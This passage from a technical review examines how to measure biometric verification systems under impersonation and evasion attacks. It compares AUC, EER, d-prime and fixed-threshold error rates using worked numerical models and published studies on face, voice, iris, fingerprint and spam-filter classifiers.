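| Without matched examples | 12.96% | 94.40% | 90.81% |
| With matched examples | 8.33% | 98.00% | 96.72% |

A low EER here means that the reconstructed voices were easy to tell apart by intended speaker. The attack without alignment had the lowest EER of the three, but the system accepted it least often at both fixed thresholds. At the stricter threshold, the system accepted only 6.09% of attempts made without alignment, compared with 90.81% when the attacker aligned the embeddings without matched examples.

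The table also shows that reporting only one fixed threshold can mislead. Without alignment, three quarters of the attack scores fell between the two thresholds, so a modest tightening stopped most of the attacks. The handwriting attack was similarly sensitive to the threshold when the attacker had no access to the target encoder. With an alignment that needed no matched examples, the system accepted 54.64% of attacks at a threshold where ordinary impostors succeeded 12.72% of the time, but only 0.55% at a threshold where they succeeded 1% of the time. At the stricter threshold, the attack succeeded less often than impostors who submitted their own handwriting.

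### Verifying people by how they hold a phone

The EER can be a poor guide to performance at a fixed threshold even without an attack. In *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) studied whether the motion of a phone during a selfie can help verify the person taking it. They used the phone's motion sensors to record 375 selfie captures by 30 people. They trained classifiers to recognise the 30 people and used the probability that a classifier assigned to the claimed person as the score. The other participants served as ordinary impostors.

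The researchers found the EER by sweeping the threshold through the test scores. They also set a threshold on the training data that was meant to reject 1% of genuine attempts, and applied it unchanged to the test data. The table gives the results for the six classifiers they tested with nine sensor channels.

| Classifier | EER | FNMR at the preset threshold | FMR at the preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
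| WEASEL+MUSE | 1.07% | 1.40% | 7.01% |
| catch22 | 4.85% | 1.24% | 65.5% |
| QUANT | 5.06% | 1.07% | 57.9% |
| r-STSF | 5.09% | 1.04% | 52.8% |
| ResNet | 6.76% | 3.78% | 34.0% |
| MR-HYDRA | 9.85% | 0.00% | 100% |

With an EER of 5.06%, QUANT still accepted 57.9% of impostors at the preset threshold. Some increase was inevitable, because cutting the FNMR from about 5% to 1% requires a lower threshold, which lets in more impostors. But if the scores followed two normal distributions of equal width, an EER of 5.06% would correspond to an FMR of only about 16% at QUANT's FNMR. Rantahalvari and colleagues attribute the gap to scores that are separable but poorly graduated near low-FNMR thresholds. Averaging the EER over users may also have contributed, because it probably allowed each user a different threshold, whereas the preset threshold was the same for everyone.

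MR-HYDRA accepted every impostor, probably because nearly all its scores were 0 or 1. If more than 1% of genuine attempts score 0, the only threshold that rejects at most 1% of them is 0, which every impostor also passes.

The study used one phone model, and each person took part in a single seated session, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real product. But the measures can disagree in other systems too. If a system's score distributions have an unusual shape before an attack, even an accurate EER is not enough to infer how many attackers pass the deployed threshold.

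### How many trials a fixed threshold needs

An error rate at a strict threshold is estimated from few errors. If the true FMR is α, N impostor comparisons produce Nα false matches on average. With 10,000 comparisons and an FMR of 0.1%, the average is 10. Researchers in computer vision often treat 10 errors as the minimum, a looser standard than the 30 errors discussed earlier. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 errors leave an uncertainty of about 62% in either direction.

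An attack acceptance rate is usually easier to estimate than the clean FMR, because successful attacks produce many acceptances. In the numerical model, 1,000 independent impersonation attempts would produce about 138 acceptances, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 16% for the rate, while 1,000 ordinary attempts would produce about one. It is therefore much less certain that the attack multiplied the FMR by 140 than that the system accepted 13.8% of attackers. If the clean FMR of 0.1% came from 10 errors, the factor could be from about 85 to 360.

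A test may also produce no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes the chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The approximation works for large N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A system that rejects all 1,000 attacks in a test may still have an attack acceptance rate of 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks without a success. In a separate experiment, Rantahalvari and colleagues recorded six replay attacks in which the phone lay on a table or mount, and several of their detectors rejected all six. With so few attacks, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39% on the attack acceptance rate for those detectors, even if the six recordings count as independent.

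A threshold derived from a limited set of clean scores is an estimate. With 10,000 impostor scores and a target FMR of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth highest score, and in the numerical model it would typically be off by about 0.1. An error of that size would put the attack acceptance rate at 16.1% if the threshold were too low (2.99) and 11.7% if it were too high (3.19).

Collecting more data will not correct a threshold set on people the model was trained on. Dai and colleagues found that many people in face recognition benchmarks also appear in the models' training data. Training pushes these people's faces apart, which removes the highest impostor scores from the test and makes the threshold too low for strangers. When they removed the overlapping people from one test set and left the model unchanged, the FNMR rose by a factor of 3.6 at an FMR of 0.01% and 13.9 at an FMR of 0.0001%.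 Removing the same number of people at random did not have this effect. An operator who took a threshold from the original benchmark would admit more strangers than intended, and probably more attackers too.

### Pairs that share a person

The calculations so far treat comparisons as independent, but a tester usually creates many pairs from a limited number of people. G people form G(G − 1)/2 pairs of different people, so 246 people are enough for 30,000 impostor pairs, with each person appearing in about 245 of them. A person whose face the matcher easily confuses with others can therefore produce many false matches.

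Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give the variance of the estimated FMR when every person is compared with every other:

Variance = 2V / (G(G − 1)) + 4(G − 2)C / (G(G − 1))

Here V is the variance of the result for one pair of people, and C is the covariance between two pairs that share a person. The first term falls roughly with the square of the number of people, but the second falls only in proportion to that number, so it eventually dominates. With one comparison per pair of people, let N be the number of pairs and ρ = C/V the correlation between pairs that share a person. The effective number of independent comparisons is then

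N_eff = N / (1 + 2(G − 2)ρ)

With 1,000 people there are 499,500 pairs. A correlation of 0.001 reduces the effective number of pairs to about 167,000, and a correlation of 0.01 reduces it to about 24,000. At an FMR of 0.1%, 24,000 effective pairs give about 24 independent errors instead of 500, and the uncertainty grows from about ±9% to ±40%.

Dai and colleagues measured the effective number of independent comparisons on IJB-C, a widely used face benchmark with 3,531 people. Its official protocol has 15.6 million impostor comparisons, but at an FMR of one in a million these were equivalent to 2.7 million independent ones. The benchmark would therefore produce fewer than three independent false matches at that FMR, which is fewer than either the 10-error or the 30-error rule requires.

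Fogliato and colleagues tested several ways of calculating confidence intervals on simulated data and police photographs. In the simulations, intervals that ignored the fact that pairs can share a person were too narrow. Intervals from two bootstrap methods common in face recognition were also too narrow. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the test data, with replacement, to measure how much the result varies. These two methods resample people but do not correctly reproduce the dependence between pairs. Two other bootstraps, which weight each pair by how often both of its members appear in the sample, worked well when errors were common. They can fail when the error rate is near zero, because a test with no errors yields no errors in any resample, and the interval shrinks to a single point. The researchers recommend a Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that remains usable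 near zero, with the variance adjusted for shared people.

Attack trials have further sources of dependence. One attacker may target many people, several attempts may use the same fake finger, and one neural network may generate every synthetic voice. *Evaluation of direct attacks to fingerprint verification systems* accounts for some of this dependence by basing its intervals on a beta-binomial model, in which error rates vary between people and repeated samples from one person are correlated. If a test includes only one method of making fakes, such a model cannot show how well a different method would work.

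### Resampling clean and attacked scores together

To estimate the change an attack causes, a tester can often run the same pairs with and without it. The two scores from each pair are then correlated, since a genuine pair that scores high before an evasion attack will usually still score relatively high afterwards. An interval for the change should account for this correlation.

Suppose an attack on the numerical model lowers every genuine score by only 0.1. At the deployed threshold, the TMR falls from 81.9% to 79.1%, a loss of 2.8 percentage points. If the tester uses 1,000 independent genuine pairs for the clean measurement and a different 1,000 for the attack, the 95% interval for the loss is 2.8 ± 3.5 points, which includes zero. If the tester attacks the same 1,000 pairs, the result changes only for pairs that started within 0.1 above the threshold, and the interval narrows to 2.8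 ± 1.0 points, which excludes zero without requiring more data.

A paired bootstrap can give a confidence interval for the change in FMR or TMR when the data are dependent. Ahmed and Imtiaz used one to compare two matchers, drawing the same pairs for both in each resample. For an attack, the tester would draw people at random with replacement instead, because resampling pairs can understate the variance when the same people appear in many of them, as Ahmed and Imtiaz acknowledge. The tester would then take the clean and attacked scores of the pairs these people form and calculate the change in FMR or TMR. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

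If the operator has already fixed the threshold, every bootstrap resample should use that value. If the study derives the threshold from clean scores, it should derive it again from the clean scores in each resample and apply it to both conditions. Deriving a separate threshold from the attacked scores would measure the effect of retuning instead. When the clean FMR is based on only a few errors, the bootstrap has the weakness near zero described above, so an adjusted Wilson interval for each rate is safer.

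Whether an interval resamples drawings or people can change the conclusion, as the handwriting experiment shows. At the strictest threshold, the two decoders differed by about 11 points (44.3% against 33.4%) on about 5,400 drawings made by only about 94 people. If the drawings were independent, this difference would be far too large to be chance. In the worst case, where all of one person's drawings succeed or fail together, an unpaired comparison would have a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference would not be conclusive. Both decoders worked from the same drawings, so a paired interval that resampled people would probably be narrower and could settle whether the second decoder was really better.

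## Summarising the shift by AUC or equal error rate

Papers often reduce a ROC curve's shift to one number, such as a fall in AUC from 0.99 to 0.92. Any such number gives some thresholds more weight than others, and the deployed threshold may get almost none. *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems* (Sugrim, Liu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 35 recent papers on authentication systems that use machine learning. Only 16 showed the ROC curve, while 22 gave a single-number summary meant for comparing systems.

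### What each summary averages over

Let T(u) be the TMR at the threshold where the FMR is u. The AUC is the average height of the curve:

AUC = ∫₀¹ T(u) du

AUC gives equal weight to every FMR from 0 to 100%, so the range below 0.1% gets one thousandth of the total weight and the range above 10%, where no secure system operates, gets nine tenths.

Partial AUC covers only the FMRs up to some limit b. Dividing the area by b turns it into the average TMR in that range:

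Average TMR up to b = (1/b) ∫₀ᵇ T(u) du

If a partial AUC is not divided by the width of its range, it depends on that width, so values computed with different limits are not comparable. A standardised version rescales the area so that guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A paper that reports a partial AUC has to state which version it used.

The area on a logarithmic FMR axis gives equal weight to each tenfold range of FMR:

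Log-FMR area = ∫ₐᵇ T(u) d log₁₀ u / (log₁₀ b − log₁₀ a)

With a = 0.1% and b = 100%, the FMR ranges 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100% each get a third of the weight.

The other three summaries do not average over the curve. The EER and the TMR at a fixed FMR, T(α) for a chosen rate α, each describe one point on it. Decidability uses only the means m and standard deviations s of the genuine (G) and impostor (I) scores:

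d′ = (m_G − m_I) / √((s_G² + s_I²)/2)

The table gives all six for the numerical model, before and after the attack that raises every impostor score by 2. The last column shows their values for a matcher that guesses at random.

| Summary | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.921 | 0.5 |
| Average TMR at FMRs up to 1% | 0.899 | 0.264 | 0.005 |
| Log-FMR area, 0.1% to 100% | 0.958 | 0.573 | 0.145 |
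| EER | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50% |
| d′ | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| TMR at 0.1% FMR, threshold recomputed | 81.9% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

The same attack reduces the AUC by less than a tenth and the average TMR at low FMRs by more than two thirds. An evasion attack that lowered every genuine score by 2 would produce the same table.

### What a change in each summary means

A drop in AUC has an exact meaning, but it depends on the attack. The quantity 1 − AUC is the chance that an impostor pair outscores a genuine pair, which equals the average FMR over thresholds drawn at random from the genuine scores. Impersonation doesn't change the genuine scores, so the drop in AUC equals the average rise in FMR over those thresholds. In the model, the average rise is nearly 8 percentage points, while the rise at the deployed threshold is about 14 points. The average is lower because half the genuine scores lie above 4, and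 the attack seldom succeeds at thresholds that high.

For evasion, the drop in AUC equals the average fall in TMR over thresholds drawn from the impostor scores. These scores cluster around 0, and 99.9% of them are below the deployed threshold of 3.09. The average fall is again nearly 8 points, but TMR at the deployed threshold falls by 68 points, from 81.9% to 13.8%. The same drop in AUC therefore understates the harm from evasion far more than the harm from impersonation.

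The EER has a useful interpretation for an operator who can choose the best threshold. If a share π of claims is genuine, the system's total error rate is

π × FNMR + (1 − π) × FMR

*Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart, 2021) shows that this rate never exceeds the EER for any π, provided that the scores are calibrated and the operator sets the threshold to suit π. A calibrated score correctly gives how many times more probable the evidence is if the pair is genuine than if it is an impostor pair. *t-EER* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes the EER as the total error rate under the worst possible mix of claims. *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression* (2026) points out that this interpretation also requires both errors to be equally serious. That is rarely true of access control, and *SVEva Fair* (2021)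 reports that NIST's speaker recognition evaluations do not promote the EER because it cannot weight the two errors differently.

An attack breaks this guarantee because the threshold stays fixed while the scores change. After the evasion attack in the model, the EER is 15.9%, but the system rejects 86.2% of genuine claims. If nearly all claims are genuine, the total error rate is more than five times the EER, which was supposed to be its maximum. The bound can also fail without an attacker. Brümmer and colleagues tested one speaker verifier on unusually clean speech, where its EER was about 0.1%. The actual error rate was far higher because the recordings differed from those used for calibration.

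The EER can also mislead a reader who needs a different operating point. In an example from Sugrim and colleagues, an application requires an FMR of 10%. Switching from a system with an EER of 19.8% to one with an EER of 18.5% reduces the TMR at that FMR from 0.8 to 0.6, even though the lower EER suggests an improvement.

If both score distributions are normal with equal width, d′ and the EER can each be calculated from the other. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) gives the relation EER = Φ(−d′/2), so a d′ of 4 corresponds to an EER of 2.3% and a d′ of 2 to 15.9%. The relation fails for other shapes. Stretching the highest scores without reordering them changes d′ but not the ROC curve, so a change in d′ alone does not prove that the system has become worse at telling people apart.

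TMR at a fixed FMR is the closest of the six to an operational error rate, if the tester sets the threshold on clean data and keeps it. BEAT's *Metrics for the evaluation of biometric performance* calls performance a priori when the threshold comes from other data and a posteriori when it comes from the test scores themselves. Brümmer and colleagues object to fixing the false acceptance rate because it stays fixed only on the data used to choose the threshold, and both error rates may change on new data. This is an advantage in a study of attacks, because the tester wants to measure that change.

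### Seven matchers compared without an attack

Ahmed and Imtiaz's results for seven matchers show how much the choice of summary matters on real scores. They did not attack any of the matchers, and they used only ordinary impostor pairs.

| Trait | Dataset | Source of the samples | Genuine pairs | Impostor pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 1,680 people | 59,489 | 2,000,000 |
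| Voice | VoxCeleb1 | 40 speakers | 310,095 | 1,000,000 |
| Iris | CASIA-Iris-Thousand | 818 eyes | 2,454 | 150,000 |
| Fingerprint | FVC2002 Set B | 50 fingers | 1,400 | 14,400 |

They based each interval on 200 bootstrap resamples of the pairs. In the paired comparisons between matchers, they counted a difference as significant if its interval excluded zero.

| Matcher | AUC | TMR at 0.1% FMR (95% interval) | EER | Log-FMR area | d′ |
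|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (face) | 0.979 | 0.922 (0.919–0.924) | 4.4% | 0.955 | 3.84 |
| FaceNet (face) | 0.985 | 0.914 (0.911–0.916) | 3.9% | 0.960 | 4.31 |
| ECAPA-TDNN (voice) | 1.000 | 0.949 (0.946–0.951) | 0.9% | 0.991 | 5.17 |
| x-vector (voice) | 0.975 | 0.453 (0.448–0.459) | 8.4% | 0.788 | 2.45 |
| open-iris (iris) | 1.000 | 0.998 (0.997–0.999) | 0.1% | 1.000 | 6.13 |
| log-Gabor (iris) | 0.825 | 0.350 (0.334–0.366) | 25.1% | 0.580 | 1.16 |
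| SourceAFIS (fingerprint) | 0.978 | 0.864 (0.852–0.876) | 6.1% | 0.929 | 1.87 |

The two voice matchers differ by only 0.024 in AUC (before rounding) but by 0.495 in TMR at an FMR of 0.1%. At that FMR, x-vector rejects more than half of genuine attempts, while ECAPA-TDNN rejects about one in twenty. A reader who saw only the AUCs would probably think the two performed similarly.

The ranking of the two face matchers depends on the metric. FaceNet's AUC is higher by 0.0065, while ArcFace's TMR at an FMR of 0.1% is higher by 0.0082, and both differences are significant. ArcFace also does better on partial AUC at low FMRs and on minimum detection cost, a weighted sum of the two error rates at the best threshold. FaceNet does better on EER and d′. It also does better on log-FMR area, which is meant to emphasise low FMRs, probably because two thirds of that metric's weight lies above an FMR of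 1%.

The table also shows that d′ is unreliable for comparing different kinds of score. SourceAFIS has a lower d′ than x-vector (1.87 against 2.45) but nearly twice the TMR at an FMR of 0.1%. The formula for normally distributed scores would give SourceAFIS an EER of 17.5%, almost three times the measured 6.1%.

The reversal between the face matchers is less certain than the gap between the voice matchers. Ahmed and Imtiaz say the reversal needs checking with a bootstrap that resamples people instead of pairs. The difference in TMR is less than one percentage point, and a single person could supply up to 2,000 of the genuine pairs. The voice gap comes from only 40 speakers, but it is so large that a wider interval would probably not remove it.

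How much of this applies to attacked curves depends on the attack. The formulas use the same weights for any curve, so a full AUC can hide a large change at one threshold whether or not an attacker caused it. In evasion, an FMR of 0.1% still corresponds to the deployed threshold, so the advice to concentrate on low FMRs applies unchanged.

Impersonation is different because the horizontal axis of the attacked curve shows the share of attackers accepted. In the model, the FMR at the deployed threshold rises from 0.1% to 13.8% when impostor scores increase by 2. A partial AUC over FMRs up to 1% on the new curve therefore excludes that threshold and covers only those strict enough that at most 1% of attacks succeed. Restricting the summary to low FMRs makes a comparison of clean systems more realistic, but it can hide a successful impersonation attack.

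### An attack that always succeeds but looks milder

Two attacks on the numerical model show how large this effect can be. In attack A, the attacker adjusts every attempt until it scores 3.14, just above the deployed threshold of 3.09. Stopping there makes sense if larger changes are easier to notice. In attack B, the attacker raises every impostor score by 3, so the mean becomes 3 and the standard deviation stays at 1.

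Attack A succeeds in 100% of attempts and attack B in 1 − Φ(3.09 − 3) = 46.4%. Neither attack changes the genuine scores, so the TMR at the deployed threshold is 81.9% for both.

| Measure | No attack | Attack A | Attack B | Worse attack by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts accepted at 3.09 | 0.1% | 100% | 46.4% | A |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.805 | 0.760 | B |
| EER | 2.3% | 19.5% | 30.9% | B |
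| d′ | 4 | 1.22 | 1 | B |
| Log-FMR area, 0.1% to 100% | 0.958 | 0.805 | 0.319 | B |
| Average TMR at FMRs up to 1% | 0.899 | 0.805 | 0.055 | B |
| TMR at 0.1% FMR, threshold recomputed | 81.9% | 80.5% | 1.8% | B |

The AUC for attack A is the probability that a genuine score exceeds 3.14, which is Φ(4 − 3.14) = Φ(0.86) = 0.805. For attack B it is Φ(1/√2) = 0.760. The EER for A is 19.5% because its ROC curve is flat at a TMR of 80.5%, where the false non-match rate is 19.5%, and interpolation along the flat part gives the point where the false match rate is the same.

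The reversal occurs because the averages cover many thresholds, while the system uses only one, at which attack A always succeeds. Of thresholds drawn from the genuine scores, 19.5% are at or below 3.14, where A always succeeds, and the rest are higher, where it always fails, so its average success rate is 19.5%. Attack B succeeds some of the time at almost every threshold, and its average is 24.0%.

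The measures that focus on low FMRs give the most misleading result. When the tester recomputes the threshold, attack A seems to lower the system's TMR by only 1.4 percentage points, although the system accepts every attacker.

This small loss is still useful to the operator. Raising the threshold to 3.2 would stop attack A completely and reduce the TMR only to 78.8%, while B would still succeed 42.1% of the time. B is therefore the worse attack if the operator can retune and the attacks stay the same. However, an attacker who learned of the new threshold could probably adjust A to aim for a slightly higher score.

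### An AUC below 0.5

An impersonation attack can raise impostor scores above typical genuine scores. An image that an attacker has optimised against the score can sometimes match the reference more closely than a second photograph of the enrolled person does, because lighting, pose and expression vary between photographs.

If every impostor score in the model rises by 5, the impostor mean becomes 5, which is above the genuine mean of 4. The AUC falls to Φ(−1/√2) = 0.240, and the system accepts 97.2% of attackers at the deployed threshold. The equal error rate (EER) is 69.1%, at a threshold of 4.5. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) gives the range of the EER as 0% to 50%, but that upper limit holds only while genuine scores tend to be higher than impostor scores. The thesis treats the EER as accurate only if a higher score makes a pair more likely to be genuine.

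The standard remedy for an AUC below 0.5 is to reverse the predictions. Hand (2009) notes in *Measuring classifier performance* that this produces an AUC above 0.5. Here it would raise the AUC from 0.240 to 0.760. The reversed system would accept pairs that score below the threshold. With a threshold of 4.5, it would accept 69.1% of genuine users and 30.9% of attackers.

A system with reversed predictions would also accept almost every ordinary impostor, because their scores have a mean of 0 and would very rarely exceed 4.5. An attacker could get in by submitting his own face unaltered. The AUC does not reflect this problem because the attacked curve includes only genuine pairs and attacks, not ordinary impostors. Reversing the predictions works for a fixed set of scores from two groups, but a verification system also has to reject ordinary impostors, and an attacker can choose whether to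 attack.

### A small drop can mean a weak matcher

A system's AUC can drop only slightly under attack because the system was already inaccurate, although researchers sometimes treat the smaller of two drops as evidence of the more robust system. For example, a matcher that assigned random scores would ignore its input, so no attack could affect its scores, and its AUC would be 0.5 before and after. At a threshold with an FMR of 0.1%, it would also reject 99.9% of genuine users.

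A weak matcher may show a small drop in AUC because it had little accuracy to lose. If its genuine and impostor means are only 0.2 standard deviations apart, its AUC is 0.556. An attack that closes this gap lowers the AUC by 0.056 and leaves the matcher at chance. Raising impostor scores by 2 lowers the model's AUC by more, but only to 0.921.

The Gini coefficient shows this difference because it corrects for chance. Hand defines it as 2 × AUC − 1, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The weak matcher's coefficient falls from 0.112 to 0, while the model's falls from 0.995 to 0.843, which is 85% of its original value.

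Even among useful matchers, the drop in AUC depends heavily on its starting value. Suppose two matchers have impostor scores with a mean of 0 and genuine scores with means of 4 and 2, and an attack raises the impostor scores of both by 1. With the threshold set at 3.09 for an FMR of 0.1% before the attack, both accept 1.8% of attackers. The stronger matcher's AUC falls by 0.015 (from 0.998 to 0.983) and the weaker one's by 0.161 (from 0.921 to 0.760). The difference between these drops comes entirely from how well the matchers recognised genuine users before the attack.

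The same limit applies to drops in TMR. At an FMR of 0.1%, the log-Gabor iris matcher in the study by Ahmed and Imtiaz had a TMR of 0.350, so no attack could lower it by more than 35 percentage points. Open-iris could lose 40 points and still accept nearly 60% of genuine users. A low attack acceptance rate has a similar weakness, since a system that rejects everyone also rejects every attacker. Reporting the values before and after the attack, along with the TMR at the same threshold, prevents readers from mistaking poor baseline performance for robustness.

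### The case for the AUC

The AUC's main advantage is that it needs no threshold. A researcher who publishes a new matcher may not know who will use it or what FMR they will want. As Hand acknowledges, the AUC leaves the researcher no choices to make, so anyone with the same scores gets the same value. *Enhancement of a Text-Independent Speaker Verification System by using Feature Combination* (2024) prefers it to the EER because the EER describes only one point of the curve. It also cites work in which optimising for AUC made speaker verification more robust than optimising for EER did, especially in noise.

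The AUC is also statistically stable because every score contributes to it, whereas the TMR at a strict FMR depends on a threshold set by a few of the highest impostor scores. For SourceAFIS, the 95% interval was 0.005 wide for the AUC and 0.024 wide for the TMR at an FMR of 0.1%. But a narrower interval does not always make differences easier to detect, because the differences may shrink too. For x-vector, the AUC interval was roughly ten times narrower than the TMR interval, but the gap between the two voice matchers was about twenty times smaller in AUC than in TMR.

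Hand nevertheless argues that the AUC is incoherent, because it weights the two kinds of error differently for different classifiers. Suppose a false match is r times as bad as a false non-match. Each value of r has a threshold that minimises the expected loss. The average of these minimum losses is proportional to 1 − AUC only if the thresholds have the same distribution as the scores. The scores therefore determine how much weight each value of r receives, although the relative severity of the errors should depend on the application.

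An attack creates this problem within a single system. In the model, with equal numbers of genuine and impostor claims, a threshold of 3.09 is best when a false match is about 78 times as harmful as a false non-match. After the attack raises impostor scores by 2, the same threshold is best when a false match is only 1.2 times as harmful. On Hand's interpretation, the AUCs before and after the attack weight the two errors differently, although the operator's priorities have not changed.

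Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses one fixed distribution of relative costs for every classifier. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) proposes a default in which errors on the rarer class are usually the more serious ones. This suits fraud detection, where fraudulent transactions are rare and expensive to miss. In biometric tests, however, genuine pairs are usually the rarer class, so the default would treat rejecting a rightful user as worse than admitting a stranger. A security study would need its own cost distribution, as Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend for any application. The H measure also assumes that the threshold is set optimally for each relative cost. With equal class sizes and Hand's original default, attack B would still be rated as worse than attack A.

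Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from assuming optimal thresholds, which users often fail to choose. They instead take the score of a randomly chosen example as the threshold and treat all relative costs as equally likely. With the two classes weighted equally, this gives

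Expected loss = (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

The loss here is a weighted average of the two error rates. A lower AUC always means a higher expected loss, and the costs no longer depend on the classifier. Hand's objection does not affect the AUC's basic meaning as a probability.

This is a good defence of the AUC for comparing matchers whose future use is unknown, but it is less convincing for an attack on a deployed system. In the numerical model, the expected loss rises from 0.251 to 0.289 when impostor scores rise by 2. However, half the thresholds used to calculate the 0.289 come from the attackers' own scores, whereas the operator set the threshold at 3.09 before those scores existed.

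Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend choosing thresholds in a way that matches what is known about how the classifier will operate, then comparing expected losses. A deployed system's threshold is known, and averaging over other thresholds discards that knowledge. For a matcher with no known deployment, a researcher can report the AUC alongside the error rates at several thresholds set on clean data, such as those giving FMRs of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. This would make Attack A's effect obvious, since its acceptance rate would be 100% at the first two thresholds and zero at the third.

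## What the test assumes about the attacker

A ROC curve measured under attack depends on the attacker as well as the matcher, so a stronger or better-informed attacker will produce a different curve from the same system.

Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition, write this dependence as a formula:

Robustness = Evaluate(S, ⟨P, K, G, C⟩)

S is the system, P is the type of perturbation the attacker uses, and K, G and C are the attacker's knowledge, goal and capability. Biggio and colleagues use a similar scheme, in which the tester states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, then works out the best attack such an attacker could make. In their experiment on spoofing one of two traits, the attacker knew the target's identity and which traits the system used, but not the decision rule.

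### Knowledge, tools and budget

Tong and colleagues tested evasion attacks on two public face matchers, VGGFace and FaceNet. The attacker knew neither the training data nor the network's design, and computed the perturbations on substitute models. They used 100 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and set the threshold to give a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. They digitally applied four kinds of perturbation: tiny changes to every pixel, coloured stickers on the cheeks and forehead, a patterned spectacle frame and a patterned face mask. The table gives the share of genuine pairs the system rejected.

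| Matcher | All pixels | Stickers | Spectacle frame | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 26% | 56% | 79% | 67% |
| FaceNet | 55% | 13% | 54% | 62% |

VGGFace was more robust than FaceNet to changes across all pixels, but less robust to stickers and spectacle frames. With 100 pairs, these differences of 25 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5-point difference for masks could be. A paper that tested only one kind of perturbation could therefore have reported either matcher as more robust, depending on which kind it tested.

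The attacker's knowledge of the system can matter even more. In a separate experiment, Tong and colleagues adapted the networks to recognise 100 known people and measured how often an attack caused a wrong answer. Against the FaceNet version, stickers succeeded 1% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the system or knew only its training data, 92% when he knew only its architecture, and 100% when he knew both. These percentages are for identification and do not carry over to verification at a strict threshold, but they show that testing with a poorly informed attacker can make a fragile system look safe.

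The budget also includes the effort an attacker can spend on each image. An attacker who cannot compute a new perturbation for every face may have to use one design for a whole batch. Against ArcFace101, the most robust of the five networks, sticker attacks succeeded 93% of the time with a separate design for each face, 15% with one design shared by five faces, and never with one shared by twenty. Sharing a design weakened face mask attacks much less, and one design for twenty faces still succeeded 67% of the time.

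### Performance against attack strength

Because the result depends on the attacker's budget, a tester can repeat the attack with increasing budgets and plot performance against budget. Biggio and colleagues did this for spam filters. Spam filtering differs from biometric verification, but the filter also scores each sample and compares the score with a threshold.

The researchers took 20,000 emails from a public collection in chronological order, using the first 10,000 for training and the rest for testing. They compared two kinds of linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. This gave eight models. Each model computed a score

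g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

where xᵢ is 1 if the email contains word i and 0 if it does not. A higher score meant that the email looked more like spam.

The attacker knew every weight w and could change a limited number of words in each spam email. He could add words with negative weights, which are typical of legitimate email, and disguise words with positive weights, for example by misspelling them. His best strategy was to make the changes that lowered the score most, until he reached the limit. The researchers simulated this by editing the lists of zeros and ones, without rewriting any emails.

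They measured performance by the partial AUC at false positive rates up to 10%, where a false positive is a legitimate email marked as spam. This is a sound choice for this attack because legitimate emails did not change, so a given false positive rate corresponded to the same threshold before and after.

Without an attack, the eight models performed very similarly, and a designer could have chosen any of them. Their results diverged as the attacker changed more words, with logistic regression using 20,000 words doing best at every attack strength. The partial AUC of all eight models reached zero after 30 to 50 changes, so they caught no spam even at a threshold that would have marked 10% of legitimate emails as spam.

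Attack strength can also be the share of the training data that an attacker controls. In another experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained a network intrusion detector on traffic that included an attacker's packets. They compared two settings of a parameter that controls how closely the detector fits its training data. The closer fit gave slightly better results without an attack, but worse results once the attacker supplied about 1% of the training data. Results with the looser fit hardly changed until the attacker's share exceeded 30%. The better setting therefore depends on how much of the data an attacker could realistically supply.

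An attack-strength curve also helps check the attack itself. If there were no limit on how much an impersonator could change his photograph, he could turn it into a copy of the victim's, so the attack acceptance rate should rise with attack strength to at least the rate for genuine users. If it levels off well below that, the tester's search has probably failed to find attacks that exist.

### Attacks aimed at one threshold

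The spam experiment could use one set of altered emails at every threshold because the attacker pushed each score as low as the budget allowed. If an attack stops as soon as it passes the deployed threshold, reusing its scores at other thresholds does not give a valid curve. For example, Attack A placed every impostor score in the numerical model at 3.14. Those scores all fail at a threshold of 3.2, although the attacker could aim higher.

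To calculate how often a re-aimed attack would succeed, the tester has to know how far the attacker can raise a score. In 1,000 attempts on the model, the lowest original impostor score would be about −3.2, so an attacker who brought all of them to 3.14 must have been able to raise a score by at least about 6.3. Suppose the limit is 6.4. A re-aimed attack at threshold t then succeeds if the original score was at least t − 6.4, which has probability 1 − Φ(t − 6.4).

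| Threshold | Genuine users accepted | Attack A, computed once for 3.09 | Attack re-aimed at each threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 81.9% | 100% | 99.95% |
| 3.2 | 78.8% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 0% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 15.9% | 0% | 91.9% |

The AUC is 0.805 for the scores computed once but 0.045 for the re-aimed attack. Raising the threshold does almost nothing to stop the re-aimed attack, even when the system rejects five out of six genuine users.

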